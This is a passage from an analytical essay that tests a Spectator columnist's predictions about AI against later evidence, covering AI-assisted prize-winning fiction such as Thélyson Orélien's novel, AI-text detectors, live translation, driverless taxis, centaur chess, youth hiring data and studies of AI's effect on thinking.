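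Four months earlier he had been more generous to his critics, calling them "half right". AI in 2023 did mostly produce rubbish, he wrote, but they had forgotten that it would improve. He also said he stood by every word of his original forecast. But in that forecast he had called fan fiction and self-published novels instantly doomed, which contradicts his admission that AI mostly produced rubbish.

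Some readers have replied to Thomas by name, but briefly. When a user of Free Republic, an American conservative forum, reposted Thomas's column about the French novel, one reader thought he was "waving his flag". The user answered that he was reporting the news. Another reader complained that a headline should state whether AI wrote the book, not ask.

Fuller replies to his position come from people who don't mention him. After OpenAI showed off a model that wrote a metafictional story about grief, a contributor to The Spectator placed it at the "creative writing graduate stage of sentimentality" and preferred reading the back of a toothpaste tube. In *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, O'Sullivan considers it settled that AI can write a prize-winner, but of little consequence. He was responding to the Commonwealth Short Story Prize affair of May 2026, which Thomas also wrote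 about that month.

Thomas gave little weight to the detectors that had marked the winning Caribbean story as machine-made, calling such programs highly unreliable. He relied more on the story's strained similes and on its writer's recent enthusiasm for AI on LinkedIn. A wider check suggests the detectors deserve more credit. Leslie (2026) reports that a detector classified every winning story since 2012 as human-written except one from 2025 and three from 2026. If there were five winners each year, as in 2026, the detector judged about 65 stories up to 2024 without a false alarm. This check doesn't measure how often detectors miss machine-written stories. In the 2025 experiment, the best detectors flagged only 3 per cent of the passages from the specially trained model, against 97 per cent of those from ordinary prompting.

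### The French book of the year

In *Did AI write the French book of the year?*, Thomas (2026) said that events had proved him right. The book was *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") by Thélyson Orélien, a poet who left Haiti and settled in Quebec. In the novel, a schoolteacher flees the gangs of Port-au-Prince. Within five weeks it had won four prizes and was on the lists for the Goncourt, France's most important literary award, and three others. On the day of the fourth prize, an anonymous account on X put parts of the novel through a detector called Pangram and said that AI had written almost all of it. In *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA*, Bock (2026) describes how the press then tested his prose again and found old plagiarism. Orélien denied using AI and said the campaign against him was racist.

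Thomas agreed that nobody should be convicted on Pangram alone. He gave more weight to a blogger's test of twenty texts Orélien wrote between 2010 and 2017. Pangram rated fourteen as human, six as mixed and none as AI. Thomas concluded that either Orélien's style had changed drastically in about 2023 or another voice had intruded.

The test is weaker than Thomas makes it sound. ChatGPT did not exist in 2017, so Pangram was presumably wrong about the six mixed texts, almost a third of the sample. The old texts are also a poor guide to how Orélien writes, because some of his early prose was not his own. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*, the Montreal newspaper La Presse found that a column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of a Philippine article. That report appeared on the same day as Thomas's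 column, so Thomas could hardly have known about it.

Better evidence came a month later. Boréal, Orélien's Canadian publisher, stood by him at first, but then collected the working versions of the novel and hired an outside party to examine them. The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026) reported on 21 October that the analysis had found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents, and that Boréal had ended its relationship with him. The company said it did not know how much AI had contributed and probably never would. Orélien says he finished a draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If so, AI may have done anything from polishing his book to rewriting most of it.

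Thomas had claimed victory without waiting for the answer. He argued that either the French literary establishment had wept over bad AI writing or a machine could now write a prize-winning novel about exile, and that both meant the end of writing. He left out the possibility that Orélien wrote the novel with AI's help. This is strange, because in May he had said that literature was entering its "centaur" phase, in which a good writer using AI would outperform either alone. And if the judges did fall for bad prose, that mainly reflects on their judgment.

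Writing about the Commonwealth story in *AI paranoia has come for fiction*, Sam Leith, The Spectator's literary editor, says AI is very good at the solemn similes and portentous rhythms that prize critics claim to like. If he is right, some prize-winning fiction is easier to automate than Thomas implied when he said AI would replace the most ambitious literature last.

The novel's fate also supports the exceptions he had dismissed as niche. The Goncourt academy removed it from its list on 25 September, saying that its role was to honour literature written by humans. Only the jury's belief about the author, not the text, had changed since the academy listed it. Book buyers seemed to care less about who wrote it, or were more curious. Sales rose after the accusations and reached about 65,000 copies by 1 October, according to Noovo Info's *Les ventes du roman de Thélyson Orélien en hausse après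 la polémique* (2026).

Thomas had joked that the jury should check the winner's address in case the author was a data centre in Idaho. The prize went to Philippe Jaenada, who said on the radio the next day that he too had used AI in his novel (Euronews, *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel*, 2026). He later told RTL that the AI text amounted to half a sentence from ChatGPT (*Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché*, 2026). In Japan, Rie Kudan kept the Akutagawa Prize after saying that about 5 per cent of her novel was text from ChatGPT. Thomas described the industry's rule as "it's fine unless you are caught", but the amount of AI text also seems to matter. He predicts that robots will reach the bestseller list within two years, by September 2028.

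## What does he say AI will do to other jobs and to human skills?

Thomas expected writers to be only the first people to lose their work. In his 2023 column about worshipping AI, he predicted that jobs would go "first a trickle then a flood". He described a common fear that people would be thrown out of jobs they like and left to play mindless video games on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. He thought some of the fear was already justified, but his evidence was how far an image generator had improved in thirty months, which has little bearing on most work. He gave no date for the flood. His later columns make claims about particular trades, which are easier to test.

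### Translation

In January 2024 Thomas watched a clip of Javier Milei, Argentina's president, speaking at Davos. Milei had spoken in Spanish, but software called HeyGen made him appear to speak English in something like his own voice, with matching lip movements. In *AI just changed the world. Again*, Thomas concluded that interpreters and dubbers would soon lose their jobs. He expected virtually all language teaching to disappear too, because phones and then glasses would translate any conversation as it happened. Learning Portuguese would become a luxury, like learning the viola. He wasn't sure whether to welcome this. It might reduce the world to a "lifeless beige gloop", or it might free people from "linguistic prisons" and make them more creative.

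HeyGen had translated a recording, which is easier than interpreting live. Thomas tried live translation in Naples in autumn 2025 and described it in The Spectator's *Live-translation AirPods are the future*. Apple's earphones did not yet support Italian, so he went looking for tourists. Some German students approved of the translation on his phone, but without the earphones they couldn't hear his English in German. The software lagged because it had to wait until it had the sense of a whole sentence, and it produced gibberish when he forgot to select the right language. Then he joined a Spanish tour of underground Naples and nearly cried because, for the first time in his life, he understood what the foreigners around him were saying.

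He was delighted, and this time he made no forecast about jobs. Which?'s *We tested Apple’s Live Translation feature* was also positive, but less enthusiastic, after a trial with four bilingual speakers. The testers found it generally accurate and great for travel, but distracting, because they heard the speaker and Siri at once. An absurd mistranslation is harmless on a tour but could do a lot of harm in a court or a hospital, so interpreters' jobs are probably safest where mistakes are most serious. But translators of written text were already reporting lost work in the Society of Authors' 2024 survey.

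His forecast about language teaching looks shakier. In autumn 2026 Thomas met a young mountain guide in Morocco who told him, in self-taught English, that no one learned French any more. One guide proves little, but he had still learned a foreign language instead of relying on a phone to translate.

### Driverless taxis

In *All hail the driverless taxi*, Thomas describes his first ride in a Waymo, a driverless taxi from Google's parent company, in Los Angeles in 2025. At first, an inner voice shrieked that the car would crash at the corner. After about five minutes he had got used to it and begun to enjoy being alone, and by the end of the ride he was slightly elated. He chose Waymos for the rest of his trip, even when they cost more or took longer to arrive. He liked having no driver to talk to, and thought women travelling alone at night would feel safer.

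He concluded from this that London's cab drivers, who he said numbered 120,000, should look for new careers "ASAP". He expected some to stay in work, for instance by helping disabled passengers. He welcomed the cars, but ended by discussing the "suddenly jobless" and asking what everyone was going to do.

Taxi driving suits his argument better than most jobs, because nearly all the work is driving and few passengers pay for conversation. He called Waymos "at least 90 per cent safer" than human drivers. Waymo's own later analysis of more than 270 million miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, still a very large difference.

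London may be harder for driverless cars than Los Angeles. Jonathan Wells, also writing in The Spectator, worried about its stranger, more winding streets, though a man he interviewed saw no way for cabbies to compete with a car that is available at all hours, including for trips to Brixton. Waymo promised competitive fares in London but said it could often charge a premium, according to Fortune (2026). By August, The Irish Times' *Big reduction in costs could see explosion of robot car services* (2026) was reporting falling costs.

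The drivers probably wouldn't lose their work "suddenly". Even if each driverless car did the work of three drivers, replacing all 120,000 would require companies to build, license and maintain 40,000 cars. It is more likely that the drivers' earnings would fall for some years.

### The age of centaurs

Thomas is more hopeful about people who work with AI. In "Welcome to the age of centaurs" (autumn 2026), he recounts his dinner with the former chess player turned businessman he calls Liam. A centaur is a human and a computer working as a team, and Liam recalls that in chess "nobody thought it was cheating". He thinks people outside chess can learn from the game. Thomas had already applied the idea to literature in May.

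In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It was the first time a machine had beaten a champion in standard tournament play (ChessBase, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, 2026). Kasparov then promoted a form of the game he called "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. The name "centaur" was in use by 2001, according to messages O'Toole found in an online discussion (*centaur / reverse centaur*, 2026).

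In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov this way in León, Spain, and drew 3–3. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before, so the machines had cancelled out much of his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and when. This period makes centaurs look like a promising model for other work, because skill at using the machine beat both talent and computing power.

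Then chess programs, or engines, got much better. In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, Jacobs puts the leading engine, Stockfish, at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind would score about one point in 85 games on average, counting a draw as half a point. This is only a rough guide, because engine and human ratings come from different pools of games. Still, a human who overrules an engine this strong will usually make the team worse. Top-level correspondence chess still allows engines, and almost every game is now a draw.

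The centaur lasted perhaps fifteen years as a partnership of near equals, but professional chess has lasted much longer. Tournaments ban engines during play, and professionals use them to prepare. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), Kasparov calls himself the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era, but he stayed the world's top-rated player until he retired in 2005. Spectators want to watch people play, however well computers play. Thomas was glad to find nobody at the wheel of his taxi, which shows how little this preference for people helps cab drivers.

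Chess may also be too pessimistic a guide. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so engines could improve by playing themselves millions of times. Managing and nursing have no such clear measure of success, and people may be needed for longer in work where they have to decide what counts as a good result. This is a reason to expect the partnership between people and AI to last longer, though not forever.

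Some partnerships with AI would also be unpleasant. Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, distinguishes a centaur, a person whom a machine assists, from a "reverse centaur", a person who has to assist the machine. A worker could keep a job as a reverse centaur but hate it.

Leslie (2026), in *Why I Don’t Believe In Centaurs*, calls human–AI collaboration a myth. He begins with the provost of Dartmouth College, who had to resign over his use of AI. Student journalists ran the nine articles he had published that year through the detector Pangram, which rated all of them overwhelmingly AI-written. When they asked him for an explanation, he sent a statement that Leslie describes as entirely AI-written too. The case shows how easily the human partner can stop contributing, though not that collaboration is impossible. The Slovak grandmaster Ján Markoš sees something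 similar in chess, where he writes that players in 2026 hardly look for answers with their own heads (Markoš, in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno*).

### Have the jobs started to go?

The evidence from 2026 looks more like Thomas's trickle than his flood. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". In October, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible drop in total headcount.

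A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November, fits Thomas's claims least well. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI, such as a weak economy, must explain at least part of the Canadian decline and could explain part of the decline elsewhere.

The largest number came from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in November. White-collar employment had actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. The 1.5 million figure depends on assuming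 that the old trend would have continued.

Slower hiring can shrink a workforce as much as mass layoffs. If ten people leave a firm of 100 in a year and it hires only six replacements, it ends up with 96 staff without sacking anyone. This mostly hurts young applicants, who can't point to a job that AI took from them. Layoffs usually come with an announcement and a stated reason, but to blame AI for slow hiring, researchers have to estimate how many people firms would otherwise have hired, and interest rates or earlier overhiring can distort the estimate. So these studies give reason to worry about how young people start their careers, but they don't yet show experienced workers losing their jobs in large numbers, which is what Thomas imagined for London's cabbies.

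Many economists doubt that AI will cause mass job losses, because a job is a bundle of tasks and automating some of them can make the rest more valuable. James Bessen's standard example is the American bank teller. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in a typical urban branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40 per cent more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall.

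The reply is that higher demand protects jobs only while people are still needed for the remaining tasks. Once customers could bank by phone, they needed fewer branches, and the number of tellers fell. Thomas expects AI to do most tasks better than people. If he is right, AI would do most of the extra work that higher demand creates.

Rory Sutherland, a fellow columnist, worries that employers won't wait that long. In The Spectator's *AI will take jobs* (2025), he argues that companies could use AI to improve what people already do well, but that this is too slow to justify the sums invested. He expects sellers to promise immediate savings on wages instead, and frontline staff to lose their jobs first. He compares AI to railway ticket machines, which were a welcome option until managers closed the ticket offices. On this view, people can lose their jobs to software that does the work badly,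 because savings on wages are easier to measure than lost customers.

### Universities, thinking and reading

Thomas made his most extreme forecast about institutions in The Spectator's *Is AI eating your brain?* (2025), where he suspected that 80 to 90 per cent of universities would close within ten years. He thought the oldest and poshest might survive as finishing schools for the rich. He asked who would take on £80,000 of debt to have AI write essays that tutors would mark with AI, especially with few jobs at the end. He called the outlook "terminal" and didn't welcome it.

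His evidence was a Guardian investigation that found nearly 7,000 confirmed cases of cheating in British universities in a year, more than double the year before, and the case of a student who had defended a ChatGPT dissertation without having read it. Cheating on this scale is a good reason to distrust coursework, but universities can switch to supervised exams, which is much less drastic than closing. Britain has roughly 160 universities, so Thomas's forecast implies about 130 closures or more by 2035. That would become likely only if hiring got far worse for graduates than the 2026 studies show.

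He also declared most historians "doomed". On a visit to the Faroe Islands, he asked Claude for a 10,000-word essay on Viking slavery, and five minutes later he had one that he would have taken for the work of a top professional. But he admitted that he knew little about the subject, and he doesn't mention checking the citations. The essay also drew on what historians had already found out, so it's a better argument against paying people to summarise history than against paying them to research it.

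Thomas argues more broadly in the column that people lose mental skills when they hand them to machines, as he lost long division to the calculator. He relies on *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an MIT Media Lab study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues. They divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups. Over three sessions, one group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with neither, while caps recorded electrical activity in their brains. The unaided writers showed the strongest connections between brain regions and the ChatGPT users the weakest. In a fourth session with 18 of the participants, former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and previously unaided writers used ChatGPT.

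Thomas reports that 78 per cent of the ChatGPT group could not remember their essays minutes later. The figure appears to come from the fourth session, where it would mean seven people out of nine. They were asked to quote a sentence, which is harder than remembering what an essay said. He is most depressed that their brain activity "stayed low" when they wrote without ChatGPT. But they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people who had worked without tools had already done so three times, and that practice might explain some of the difference. The experiment is decent evidence that people engage less with an essay when software writes it. It can't show lasting harm to anyone's ability to think, because it measured a few essays, not years of use.

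A year later, in "Help! I've forgotten how to read", Thomas wrote that he suspected he was losing the ability to read books. He had already lost the knack of writing longhand after decades of using computers and smartphones. Many people could say the same, but most of the decline in reading came before chatbots. Newport cites figures in *Why Reading Matters* showing that the proportion of American adults who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28 per cent in 2004 to 16 per cent in 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. AI could make the habit rarer by summarising books for people who would once have read them, but Thomas's loss of longhand suggests that a skill can fade without AI.
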